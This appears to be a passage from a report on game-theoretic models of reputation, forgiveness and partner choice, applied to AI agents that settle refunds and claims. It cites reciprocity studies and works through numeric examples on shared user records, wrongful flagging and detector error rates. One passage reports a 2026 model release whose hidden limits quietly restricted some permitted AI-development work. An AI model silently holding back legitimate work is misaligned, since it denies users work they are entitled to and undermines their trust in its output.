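| 33% or less | cooperation fails |

Word of mouth sustains cooperation less well in large populations. In simulations where about ten onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies made up an average of 90% of a population of 20, but only 18% of a population of 100.

In the earlier example, a user made a $20 false claim, and lenient service next time was worth $40 on average. The condition also applies there if a different company provides the next service. If a share r of companies know about the lie, lying costs the user r × $40 on average, so at least half must know for a $20 lie not to pay. For a $4 claim, a tenth would be enough. A company that hasn't heard about a false claim affects the user's incentives the same way as one that forgives it. If only half of companies know, a $20 lie pays if any of them forgives it.

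In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived a similar condition for software agents that learn by trial and error. The chance of knowing a reputation, multiplied by the weight an agent gives to future rewards, must exceed c/b.

### Why image scoring undermines itself

Under Nowak and Sigmund's image scoring, helping earns a good image and refusing earns a bad one, whoever the recipient is. Suppose Anna meets Dan, a known exploiter. Refusing him saves her 1 point but gives her a bad image. If others know half of all reputations, she can expect to lose 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points before her next chance to repair her image, so she does better by helping him.

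The same result holds for other numbers. Helping good players raises a player's payoff only if r exceeds c/b, and in that case refusing to help bad players lowers it. Anna therefore does best by helping everyone, but once enough players do that, exploiters return. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, cooperation and defection alternated in endless cycles, and cooperation lasted much longer when there were no unconditional cooperators.

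Mistakes also spread refusals to people who had no part in them. If Anna fails to help someone by accident, Ben refuses to help her, and Cara then refuses to help Ben because he refused Anna. When accidental help is as likely as accidental refusal, a population of discriminators ends up helping only half the time, as two tit-for-tat players do.

### Rules that excuse a justified refusal

An assessment rule determines whether an observed act earns its doer a good or bad reputation. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) compares four well-known such rules.

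| Assessment rule | Helping a good player | Refusing a good player | Helping a bad player | Refusing a bad player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

If Dan has a bad name, Anna can refuse to help him and keep her good name under simple standing or stern judging. Under stern judging, she would lose her good name by helping him. Under shunning, she gets a bad name whether or not she helps him.

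Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched a larger set of rules, in which the verdict can also depend on the actor's own reputation, giving eight situations to judge. They found eight rules, now known as the leading eight, that keep cooperation stable when everyone holds the same opinion of each player. All eight agree on five verdicts. Helping a good player is good and refusing one is bad, whatever the actor's reputation, and a good player who refuses a bad one stays good. The other three verdicts can go either way, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, have since characterised every stable rule for shared opinions, including the leading eight, while allowing for several types of error.

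### What happens when opinions differ

It is a strong assumption that everyone has the same opinion of each person. Suppose Ben misreads one of Anna's acts, decides she is bad, and refuses to help her, believing this is justified. Everyone who still thinks well of Anna will consider his refusal unjustified and think less of him. Anyone who then refuses to help Ben will seem justified to some people but not to others.

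The next table shows how often players cooperate if they all follow one rule, help only those they consider good, and get 2% of verdicts wrong. In the middle column, everyone adopts the same verdict, even when it is wrong. The last column uses Murase and Hilbe's formula for people who judge separately, so their opinions of a player are independent of each other.

| Assessment rule | Shared opinions | Separate opinions |
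|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 98% | 87.5% |
| Stern judging | 98% | 50% |
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% |
| Shunning | 50% | 2% |

Stern judging works very well when opinions are shared, but when they aren't, its judgments are no better than chance. Simple standing holds up better because fewer kinds of disagreement result in a bad reputation.

Even so, simple standing isn't stable when people judge separately, and Murase and Hilbe prove that no cooperative rule is. If Anna's opinion of Dan gives her no clue to what Charlie thinks of him, she can't tell whether Charlie will excuse her for refusing to help Dan. Her own opinion then can't help her protect her reputation, so she does best by helping either everyone or no one. In the simple standing population above, a player who helps gives up 1 point but raises the chance of a good verdict by 84 percentage points, which is worth about 2.5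 points. Helping everyone therefore earns the most, so unconditional cooperators can spread and make it easier for exploiters to follow. In the stern judging population, helping doesn't improve a player's reputation at all.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated the leading eight in a less extreme setting. Each player saw 90% of other players' interactions and misread 5% of those. Under four of the eight rules, including simple standing and stern judging, players judged unconditional defectors to be good between 31% and 50% of the time. Under these rules, a defector improves its reputation by refusing to help another defector.

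Hilbe and colleagues then let each rule compete with always cooperate and always defect, with b five times c. Those four rules were in use less than 1% of the time. Only one, consistent standing, was in use most of the time, at 89%. It too lost some cooperation to disagreements, and cooperation in the simulations rarely exceeded 65%. (Under consistent standing, two players with bad names should help each other, which gives them a way back.)

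### Restoring agreement

Murase and Hilbe measure agreement as the chance that Charlie thinks well of Bob, given that Alice does. Cooperation becomes easier to sustain as this chance rises above the average share of good opinions. Gossip can raise it. In a model they analyse, people judge others separately and then repeatedly adopt each other's opinions about third parties. Opinions are independent if there is no gossip and become unanimous if it continues forever. People can also agree on an opinion that is wrong, for example when everybody repeats a false accusation.

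An institution can do the same job by publishing a single verdict on each person, but someone has to fund it. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, note that people who don't contribute to the monitoring can undermine the whole system. They propose giving these people a bad reputation. A shared record of dishonest users would face the same problem if some companies consulted it but never reported or checked anything. Its operators could respond by denying those companies access.

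People can also be more tolerant in how they judge. *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017) found that discriminators and unconditional cooperators can coexist stably when each person forms their own opinions of others. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) showed that simple standing can be stable with private opinions, while stern judging can't. Murase and Hilbe's proof doesn't contradict this, because people who watch the same act form related opinions even if they never talk.

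*The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata et al., 2024) proposes judging people on several observations and tolerating some bad ones, as in the rule "look twice, forgive once". If people misread 5% of acts independently, someone who always helps has only a 0.25% chance of looking bad twice. Someone who always refuses has about a 10% chance of passing, because one misreading is enough. The rule greatly reduces unfair verdicts but lets more exploiters through.

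### Forgiving an act and forgiving a record

Forgiveness can also be part of the assessment rule itself. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, describe a counterpart of GTFT that they call generous scoring. Helping always earns a good name, and refusing still earns one with probability q, whoever the recipient was. In a population of n players who misread a share ε of other people's dealings, generous scoring is an equilibrium if

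q = 1 − [c/(δb)] × [1 + (n − 2)δ] / [1 + (n − 2)(1 − 2ε)],

where δ is again the chance that the same two players meet again. The table uses b = 3, c = 1, 50 players and δ = 0.1. GTFT can't sustain cooperation in this case, because it needs δ to be at least one third.

| Dealings misread | Forgiveness rate q |
|---|---|
| 0% | 61% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 15% | 44% |
| 30% | 4% |

The rate of forgiveness has to be exact. If it were higher, players would gain by exploiting others, and if it were lower, Anna would again do better by helping Dan than by refusing him. At the exact rate, what she saves by refusing equals what she can expect to lose from the damage to her reputation. This equality also makes the equilibrium fragile, because every other strategy earns the same and can spread by chance.

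For the leading eight, how players forgive matters a great deal. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) compared players who sometimes help someone they consider bad with players who sometimes judge someone good when the rule calls for a bad verdict. The table gives the results for one of the eight rules when 5% of acts are misread. In the two middle columns, players forgave 5% of the time.

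| | Followers of the rule judged bad by each other | Exploiters judged good | Share of time defection prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgiveness | 11.6% | 7.5% | 65.8% |
| Forgiving in the act | 10.9% | 7.4% | 67.0% |
| Forgiving in the verdict | 12.5% | 13.9% | 78.6% |

Onlookers can see an act of help but not a private change of mind, so private leniency creates new disagreements. Neither kind of forgiveness helped much against defectors. The best result came under a different rule, where forgiving through acts of help about 8% of the time raised cooperation slightly.

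This suggests that when an AI agent pays a doubtful claim, it should record a goodwill payment on doubtful evidence, not an honest claim. Forgiving people by changing the record is safer when everyone does it together, for example by deleting all entries after a year.

### An artificial agent that everyone meets

Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, asked whether a machine could supply the missing agreement. Their model has 100 adaptive players, who stand in for people, and an artificial agent whose strategy never changes. Each person always helps, always refuses, or discriminates by reputation. People tend to copy others who do better, but they never copy the agent. Intended help fails 1% of the time, and judgments of reputation are wrong equally often.

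Each person has a fixed share of their dealings with the agent. The agent forms its own opinion of everyone, and all its copies hold the same opinion, as they would if they used a common database, so they all misjudge the same people.

In Pires and Santos's model, people judge each other by one of the four rules in the first table of verdicts, but they judge the agent by image scoring. This assumption is based on research suggesting that people consider intentions when judging other people but mainly look at the act when judging a machine. An agent that refuses a known exploiter therefore loses standing, even with people who would excuse a person for doing the same.

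The table shows what happens when the agent discriminates, helping people it considers good and refusing the rest.

| Rule people apply to each other | Cooperation among people without the agent | Cooperation with the agent | Disagreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | below 65% | rises | stays low |
| Simple standing | almost none | very high, even with few dealings with the agent | falls |
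| Stern judging | almost none | jumps to nearly full once dealings are frequent enough | falls |
| Shunning | almost none | jumps to nearly full once dealings are frequent enough | rises |

The agent judges people from its own dealings with them, so it can tell defectors from cooperators more easily than onlookers can. It then makes helping worthwhile by rewarding those who do it. If people's own opinions don't separate helpers from exploiters, the payoff formulas show that helping everyone beats helping no one only if the agent accounts for more than c/b of a person's dealings. When b is three times c, that is more than a third, even if the agent never misjudges anyone. Under simple standing, people's own opinions partly separate helpers from exploiters, so a smaller share is enough.

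Once cooperation takes hold, most people help everyone and leave it to the agent to help only those who deserve it. By contrast, under image scoring and simple standing, more contact with an agent that helped everyone made people less cooperative with each other, because the agent rewarded exploiters too. This is an argument against unconditional generosity, even for a company that can easily afford it.

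Judging the agent by its acts alone, rather than as people judged each other, lowered cooperation under simple standing and made cooperation harder to reach under stern judging, but easier to reach under shunning. Under stern judging, the agent reduced disagreement only when people judged it by its acts alone.

The model can't be used to answer the drift argument, because its agent keeps the same strategy however much it loses. A real principal, such as a company, pays for the agent's help and can change its policy. It also has Anna's problem, because if the public judges machines only by their acts, every justified refusal damages the company's reputation, and giving exploiters what they ask for may look cheaper than refusing them.

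Training may not lead an agent to discriminate either. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) placed one learning agent among players who followed versions of simple standing or stern judging. Standard training methods produced agents that treated everyone alike, because an act affects later rewards only indirectly, through other players' opinions of the agent. A method that traced those effects explicitly reached 99% of the benchmark for full cooperation.

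### Who would keep a user's record

Some users already have reputations of this kind. Lin and colleagues note that Uber, Airbnb and Upwork rely on customers and suppliers to rate each other. A record of how people treat AI agents could be kept in several places.

| Who holds the record | Who learns about a false claim | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One shop | only that shop | doesn't deter users who go elsewhere |
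| The developer of a model used by many shops | every shop using the model | the developer can follow a user across unrelated businesses |
| An industry database | every member | members may rely on reports that nobody has checked |
| The user, as a certificate of good conduct | anyone the user shows it to | people with bad records won't show it |

Sharing records across a developer's agents or an industry would come closest to the agreement that the models require, but it would also reduce privacy the most. To connect one person's claims across shops, whoever keeps the records needs a stable identity for that person, and the entries may reveal what the person bought. Under the condition on r, a small chance of discovery is enough to deter small false claims, so a database could collect less by listing only large claims that someone has confirmed to be false. A user who can open a new account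 under another name escapes any such record, so it affects people who keep one identity the most.

Wrongful exclusion also costs honest users more as more companies share a verdict. The review in the earlier example catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. A wrongly flagged user loses $50 each time a shop refuses them lenient service, so one refusal from each of ten shops costs them $500. If the review's mistakes are independent, requiring flags on two separate claims would cut the share of honest users affected from 5% to 0.25%, while still catching 64% of people who lie both times. But a detector that misreads photos from one model of phone will probably do so again, in every shop that uses it.

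In the models, a person with an undeserved bad reputation soon gets another chance to help someone and recovers. A user with a closed account gets no such chance, so a shared record would need expiry dates, appeals or small purchases to let people restore their standing.

The record would also need context. If a shop never delivers and the customer reverses the card payment, a database that only counts reversed payments will mark the customer down, just as image scoring marks Anna down for refusing Dan. Simple standing would require the database to record how shops behave too.

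Accounts shared by several people raise another difficulty. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the most stable rules for groups require good players to withhold help if exactly one of the others has a bad reputation. A shop that applied such a rule to households would refuse to help honest customers because one relative had a bad reputation.

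Pires and Santos stress that they don't endorse algorithmic discrimination. A reputation in their model reflects only how cooperative a person has been. A commercial score might also reflect a customer's address or way of writing, so an agent that was generous only to people with high scores would turn some people away for reasons unrelated to honesty.

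## Models of one-off dealings: anonymous users, lasting companies and freedom to leave

A shared record can't deter a user that no shop recognises, and a user who will deal with an agent only once has no later dealings to lose.

In the running refund example, a false claim gains the user $20, and lenient service next time is worth $50. A user can lose by lying only if they come back and the shop recognises them, so the continuation probability δ is the probability that both happen. If 80% of users return, the most an agent can forgive without making lying profitable is as follows.

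| Chance of recognising a returning user | Effective δ | Highest forgiveness rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 50% |
| 75% | 0.60 | 33% |
| 60% | 0.48 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0% |
| Less than 50% | below 0.40 | none |

In the last row, a user gains by lying even if the agent never forgives, and that row always applies to a user who can change names at will.

In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove that cooperation is impossible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between randomly matched, anonymous players when some of them may always take the same action. In an earlier draft, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), they suggest splitting players into smaller groups, which sacrifices some gains from trade. But a company that runs an AI agent is not anonymous, because its record remains as users come and go.

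### Customers who have to trust the company

Suppose each of a shop's customers comes once and places either a large order or a small one. A large order makes sense only if the shop's agent will be generous when something goes wrong. Stinginess saves the shop money on every claim, so a shop with only one customer would be stingy, and that customer would place a small order. A shop with a long series of customers who can read about earlier dealings has more to lose from stinginess, because later customers may respond by placing small orders.

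In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Fudenberg and Levine (1989) studied one lasting player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once but sees all previous play. The opponents believe there is some chance, however small, that the lasting player always follows the strategy it would most like to commit to. They proved that in any Nash equilibrium, a very patient lasting player then earns at least nearly as much as it would if it could commit to that strategy.

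The reason is that generous treatment can surprise customers only a limited number of times. Suppose customers place large orders when they think the chance of generous treatment is at least 60%, and start with a 2% belief that the agent is generous by fixed policy. Each time the agent is generous to a customer who thought this less than 60% likely, Bayes' rule multiplies that belief by at least 1/0.6. After seven such surprises, the belief exceeds 60%. An agent that is always generous therefore misses at most seven large orders, which matters little if thousands of customers follow.

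This guarantee depends on customers seeing how the agent behaves, which they can do with even a small order. If doubtful customers stay away altogether, nobody learns how it behaves, and the guarantee weakens.

### Challengers who test it

Reputation can also reward toughness. In the chain-store game, devised by the economist Reinhard Selten, a company with branches in many markets meets one potential competitor after another. Each competitor enters or stays out, and the company fights each entrant or gives way. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, use these payoffs, with *a* above 1 and *b* between 0 and 1.

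| What happens | Challenger earns | Company earns |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger stays out | 0 | a |
| Challenger enters, company gives way | b | 0 |
| Challenger enters, company fights | b − 1 | −1 |

For an AI agent, the challenger might be a user considering a false claim, and fighting might mean an investigation that costs more than paying the claim.

Selten showed that the company cannot frighten off later challengers by fighting early ones if everyone knows the payoffs. It has no reason to fight the last challenger, so that challenger will enter whatever happened before. Fighting the second-last challenger therefore deters no one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier challenger, back to the first.

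Kreps and Wilson added a small probability that the company gains from fighting. A company that doesn't gain will now fight anyway, because giving way once would reveal this and encourage every later challenger to enter. With n challengers still to come, the next one stays out if the probability that the company gains from fighting is above bⁿ. If b = 1/2 and ten challengers remain, a probability of one in a thousand is enough to keep the next one out.

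Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, found the same behaviour when challengers were unsure about something different. In their model, the company always loses by fighting, but challengers think there is a small chance that it follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. People can easily believe that an AI agent with fixed instructions follows such a rule. Milgrom and Roberts also found that a reputation is worth more when its owner can use it more often, and an agent that handles thousands of claims a day can use its reputation constantly.

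How well toughness deters people depends on how much they lose if an attempt fails. In Kreps and Wilson's payoffs, b is the gain from success divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from failure. The table applies their formula to a $20 false claim.

| Cost of a failed attempt to the user | b | Challengers to come before a one-in-a-thousand doubt deters the next |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.50 | 10 |
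| $2 | 0.91 | 73 |
| 50 cents | 0.98 | 280 |
| Nothing | 1 | never enough |

Users probably risk little by trying to exploit an AI agent, since a failed attempt often takes only a few minutes. Some users enjoy trying. Kreps and Wilson's second model covers challengers who may gain from entering even when the company fights. It becomes a game of chicken, where each side keeps taking losses in the hope that the other will give in first.

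Toughness can deter exploitative users even if the agent will never recognise them. In Kreps and Wilson's first model, it makes no difference whether the company faces many challengers or one who keeps returning, because challengers look only at the company's record. This adds to the drift argument, because a false claim that costs the shop $8 may seem too small to bother with, but if the user posts the result online, everyone who reads it learns that the agent gives way.

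### Which game an AI agent is in

Handling discount requests is close to the chain-store game. Every concession encourages the next user to ask, and few people choose a shop because its chatbot grants discounts. Handling refunds is closer to the trust game, because many buyers think about returns before they order. But exploiters read the same reviews as honest customers, so a refund agent is in both games.

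The chain-store game has no honest challengers, so the company's toughness never harms an honest customer. But a shop that fights every claim also fights people whose cups really did arrive cracked. Suppose a tough reputation would keep away 500 exploiters who would each cost the shop $8, saving it $4,000. If each honest customer brings in $5 of profit, toughness loses money once it drives away more than 800 of them, which is 8% of the customers of a shop with 10,000.

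A shop that can tell false claims from honest ones can have both reputations, provided it lets people know that it checks.

### When concern for reputation does harm

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a car mechanic whose desire to look good destroys all the value of the business. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) sets out the example in detail. A car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth u to the motorist and the wrong one −w, where w is larger than u. An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, so their interests don't conflict in a single visit.

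Suppose that motorists think the mechanic might be a crook who replaces every engine, and that they see only which repairs earlier customers got. With u = 1 and w = 2, a motorist stays away once the probability that the mechanic is a crook is above two thirds. A crook always replaces the engine and an honest mechanic does so half the time, so each new engine doubles the odds that the mechanic is a crook. If motorists initially see a 1% chance of a crook, they will stop coming after eight new engines in a row.

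After replacing seven engines in a row, a patient, honest mechanic is tempted to give the next car a tune-up even if it needs a new engine. The eighth motorist foresees this and stays away. Replacing the seventh engine is then as damaging to the mechanic as replacing the eighth would have been, so the mechanic is tempted to give the seventh car a tune-up too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier car, back to the first. As the mechanic becomes more patient, the most an honest mechanic can earn falls to zero.

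An AI agent that settles disputes on a marketplace could end up in the mechanic's position. Sellers decide whether to join, and they may fear that the agent refunds every buyer. A run of deserved refunds would seem to confirm that fear. To protect its reputation, the operator could have the agent refuse an honest buyer a refund, and the seller would lose that customer. The agent would become less generous because its refunds looked indiscriminate, even if no buyer had cheated.

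According to Ely and colleagues, the problem arises because customers can stay away and everything that would make them want to come has some chance of looking bad. Letting later customers see how the repairs turned out doesn't solve it unless that information is perfectly accurate. It does help if customers think the mechanic is likely enough to be committed to honest repairs. Published audits of an AI agent's decisions might create that belief about the agent. Ely and Välimäki also show that such losses are avoidable when customers have long-run objectives too, so the risk is lower for a service with regular users.

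### Why newcomers pay dues

The company's reputation can give it a reason to behave well, and perhaps deter some exploiters, but it gives users no reputation of their own to protect. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when people have reputations but can drop them freely.

In their model, players meet at random in a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, and everyone can look up what each name has done. After every round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by cooperating with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a player can defect, take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer.

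One remedy is for everyone to defect forever after any defection. In theory this sustains full cooperation, but a single mistake or malicious player ends it. A sturdier remedy is to impose dues on newcomers, who cooperate with established players even though those players sometimes defect in return. Cheating gains a player 1 point, so the dues must take at least 1 point on average from anyone who starts again. In a large population with few mistakes, established players must therefore defect against newcomers with probability 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)), and the dues reduce the average payoff by a fraction α/(2 − α).

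| Average stay | Chance that an established player defects against a newcomer | Average payoff lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 rounds | 52% | 1.0% |
| 10 rounds | 58% | 5.3% |
| 5 rounds | 69% | 11.1% |

Genuine newcomers lose out, though they have done nothing wrong, because nobody can tell them from cheats with new names. Friedman and Resnick prove that in large populations with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than this one. So a community where new names are free can't simply decide to trust strangers.

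Dues are common in practice. According to Friedman and Resnick, a seller on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to established buyers at once. When people trade cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation has to send first.

In the refund example, a liar who returns under a new name must do no better than one the shop has caught. An agent with perfect memory can forgive a caught liar half the time, so it can be lenient with newcomers only half the time. This costs an honest newcomer $25 on average, and people who shop there only once never get the better treatment that follows.

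Dues also don't deter an exploiter who is leaving for good. Friedman and Resnick's players don't know in advance when they will leave, but a tourist on the last day of a holiday does. The agent can only limit how much such a person can take.

An entry fee is a more open form of dues, but the same fee is a bigger loss to some people than to others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, players stay for ten rounds on average, and losing a unit of money matters only a hundredth as much to a wealthy player as to a poor one. To outweigh a wealthy player's 1-point gain from cheating, the fee has to exceed 100 units. A poor player would never join, because they would lose more than 100 points by paying the fee and can expect only about 10 from a lifetime of cooperation.

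They prefer "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers". An intermediary gives each person only one such name per community, without learning which name it is. In their example, Anna writes her chosen name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that she has not asked before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter inside. Anna can then show the signed letter without revealing who she is. Encryption can do the same electronically. These names would restore almost full cooperation, because anyone without one would be admitting that they might want to disappear.

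### How well AI services know their users

An AI agent's ability to recognise someone depends mostly on the service it works within. A shop's refund agent can usually look up an order, an account and a payment card, so it may be able to link two accounts that share a card. It can do less with guest orders, and an email address is weak evidence of who someone is. Friedman and Resnick described this weakness at eBay, where feedback stayed with users who changed their names but not with those who registered again using a new email address.

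General chatbots often know less about who is using them. In April 2024 OpenAI began letting people use ChatGPT without an account. People who sign in can have ChatGPT remember details from earlier chats, but they can also delete those memories or turn the feature off. This memory makes the service more convenient, but it is a poor record of conduct because users who behave badly can control what it keeps.

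Identity checks are stricter, and companies tend to reserve them for riskier uses. In 2025 OpenAI started asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its models through its programming interface. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This resembles a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, except that the company learns who the person is.

### When users can go elsewhere

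Users who can come back under a new name can usually also leave to deal with someone else. Biologists have found that this freedom, called partner choice, can favour generosity. In *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation* (2008), John McNamara and colleagues simulated animals that inherit both how much they help a partner and how much help they demand. An animal whose partner helps too little leaves to find another, and the search lowers its fitness. Uncooperative animals keep losing partners and having to search again, so helpfulness and choosiness rise together.

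According to the University of Bristol's *Why it pays to be choosy*, leaving a partner is worthwhile only if better partners exist and there is time to benefit from them. The simulation results therefore depended on how much variation mutation kept in the population. If every shop used the same model with the same refund policy, a user would gain nothing by switching, and no shop would gain customers by being generous.

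Exploiters can also use the freedom to leave. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) models players who can end a partnership after any round and find a new partner who knows nothing about them. In this model, no equilibrium has everyone cooperating from the first round, because a player could defect, leave and do the same to the next partner. If cooperating gives the partner b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the cooperator, such a player would earn 3 every round, while cooperators paired with each other would earn 2.

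New partners can protect themselves by defecting on each other at first and cooperating only if both stay. With one such round and δ = 0.8, a player who waits out that round, cheats in the next and leaves earns about 1.33 per round, against 1.6 for those who stay. These opening defections are another form of dues, with both partners bearing the loss.

Even so, in the simulations by Graser and colleagues, cooperation was 42% higher when players could leave their partners than when they could not, averaged over a wide range of benefits and continuation probabilities. Cooperators stayed together, so the players looking for new partners were increasingly those whom others had left, and exploiters mostly met other exploiters. Populations also escaped from universal defection faster. However, the simulated players made no mistakes, and both sides could leave.

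A company open to the public can't count on exploiters meeting only each other. For example, ten equally lenient shops might each have 910 honest customers who bring in $5 of profit apiece and 90 exploiters who cost $8 apiece. If one shop becomes slightly stricter than the rest, its exploiters move to the other shops and it saves $720. It comes out ahead if fewer than 144 of its honest customers, about 16%, leave as well. The other shops then have the same incentive. If only one stayed lenient, it would attract all 900 exploiters and lose $7,200 to them, more than the $4,550 its original honest customers bring in.

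This is adverse selection, in which an offer attracts most strongly the people who cost the most to serve. It explains how the drift argument can hold even if the number of exploiters never grows. Which effect is stronger depends on whether exploiters or honest customers switch providers more readily. Exploiters look for lenient shops, while most honest customers learn how a shop handles claims only when something breaks. Generosity is more likely to survive where honest users need it often enough to compare providers, as they do with an assistant they use every day.

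The lenient shop can also reserve easy refunds for customers with a year of honest purchases. This still attracts people who intend to stay, and an exploiter would first have to spend a year as a good customer. The drawback, which Friedman and Resnick identified, is that honest newcomers have to wait too.

Freedom to leave also affects which kinds of generosity survive. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) models a player who can give up points to keep a partner from dropping out, for instance through injury or bankruptcy. With b = 3, c = 1 and a 90% chance of another round, a cooperative partner is worth 20 points. Secret help that makes the partner 5 percentage points more likely to stay is worth 1 point if the partner can't be replaced, but only 0.2 if a replacement is available 80% of the time.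 If others can see the help and would treat a refusal as defection, the same chance of a replacement slightly raises the value of helping, from 19 points to 19.8.

Similarly, a company with plenty of new customers has good reason to let its agent pay a refund that a customer will mention in a review, but much less reason to have the agent point out an overcharge that a customer hasn't noticed.

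## Models of mistaken judgement: honest users taken for exploiters

An agent that is generous only to honest users has to recognise them, and it will sometimes help an exploiter or refuse an honest user, which is a false positive. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Loukides notes, in a discussion of AI guardrails, that a filter is guaranteed to stop everything dangerous only if it rejects everything.

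### When to give the benefit of the doubt

Let L be the cost of helping an exploiter, H the cost of refusing an honest user, and p the probability that a particular user is an exploiter, given all the agent knows. Helping costs pL on average and refusing costs (1 − p)H, so the agent should help when

p < H/(H + L).

This threshold has the same form as the break-even share of exploiters, but it applies to one user after the agent has looked at the evidence. If refusing an honest user and helping an exploiter do equal harm, the agent should help anyone who is more likely honest than not. If refusing an honest user does three times as much harm as helping an exploiter, the agent should help until it is 75% sure that the user is an exploiter.

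For the shop with the cracked cups, L is $8. H is harder to work out because refusing an honest claim also saves the shop $8, so the refusal costs the shop money only if the customer reacts. Suppose a customer is worth $40 in future profit, 40% of wrongly refused customers leave, and another 10% stay but retaliate with one false claim. H is then $16 + $0.80 − $8 = $8.80, and the shop should pay any claim that is less than 52% likely to be false.

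With these figures, refusing honest claims is profitable as long as fewer than about 18% of the refused customers leave. A company whose customers have nowhere else to go may therefore gain from wrongly refusing them, and only the law or its own scruples would stop it.

Some users of AI systems do react. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models. The company's users wanted to rely less on Anthropic's Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening.

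Restrictions can also put off users whose requests they don't limit. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on some work related to AI development. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release, accepts that the limits affected only 0.03% of queries and 0.1% of organisations, but argues that the damage is much greater if many more users suspect the model of holding back. Anthropic soon made the limits visible and called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.

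### Why so many flagged users are honest

Suppose 5% of users exploit, and a detector catches 90% of them and clears 95% of honest users. Of 10,000 users, 500 are exploiters, and the detector flags 450 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,500 honest users, or 475. About 51% of those flagged are therefore honest, even though the detector classifies about 95% of all users correctly.

| Share of users who exploit | Exploiters flagged | Honest users flagged | Share of flagged users who are honest |
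|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |

The detector flags 90% of exploiters and 5% of honest users, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is an exploiter by 18. When exploiters are rare, those odds start very low. If 5% of users exploit, then to cut the honest share of flagged users to 10%, the detector would have to flag only about one honest user in 190, instead of one in 20, while still catching 90% of exploiters.

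### Strangers who may come back

How much an agent loses by refusing someone also depends on whether that person would have returned, which the agent often can't know at a first meeting. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues studied how selection works under this uncertainty in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (2011).

Each simulation had 500 agents and ran for 10,000 generations. In every generation the agents formed pairs, and each pair played either one round of a donation game or a repeated game. An agent saw only a cue, a number that tended to be higher when the game was repeated. It then either played tit-for-tat or defected throughout. Agents with higher payoffs tended to leave more offspring.

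In one set of simulations, agents correctly worked out which kind of game was more likely. At first, they almost never cooperated when they believed a meeting was one-off, but selection could change how often they did. The table gives results for b = 3 and c = 1, with half of all pairs meeting only once.

| Chance that a belief in a one-off meeting is wrong | Average length of a repeated game | Cooperation despite that belief |
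|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

These results arise because one mistake loses more points than the other. Over five rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, a cooperator earns 10 points and a defector earns 3, so treating a regular partner as a passer-by loses 7 points, while helping a real passer-by loses 1. If partners reciprocate, cooperating earns more on average when the chance of a repeated game is above 1/8, or 12.5%. For ten rounds, the threshold is 1/18, or 5.6%.

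In a second set of simulations, selection acted on how much evidence agents needed before they believed a game was repeated. They ended up cooperating in about 60% of true one-off meetings and defecting in 1% of repeated games. Generosity also evolved when agents defected by accident 5% of the time and never forgave. It mainly failed to evolve when benefits were small and relationships short, so that cooperation brought little gain even in repeated games.

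These agents could not recover from a bad start, because any agent that defected in the first round kept defecting. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), Delton and colleagues conceded that hesitant or forgiving partners would weaken selection for generosity, but argued that such partners would not reverse it.

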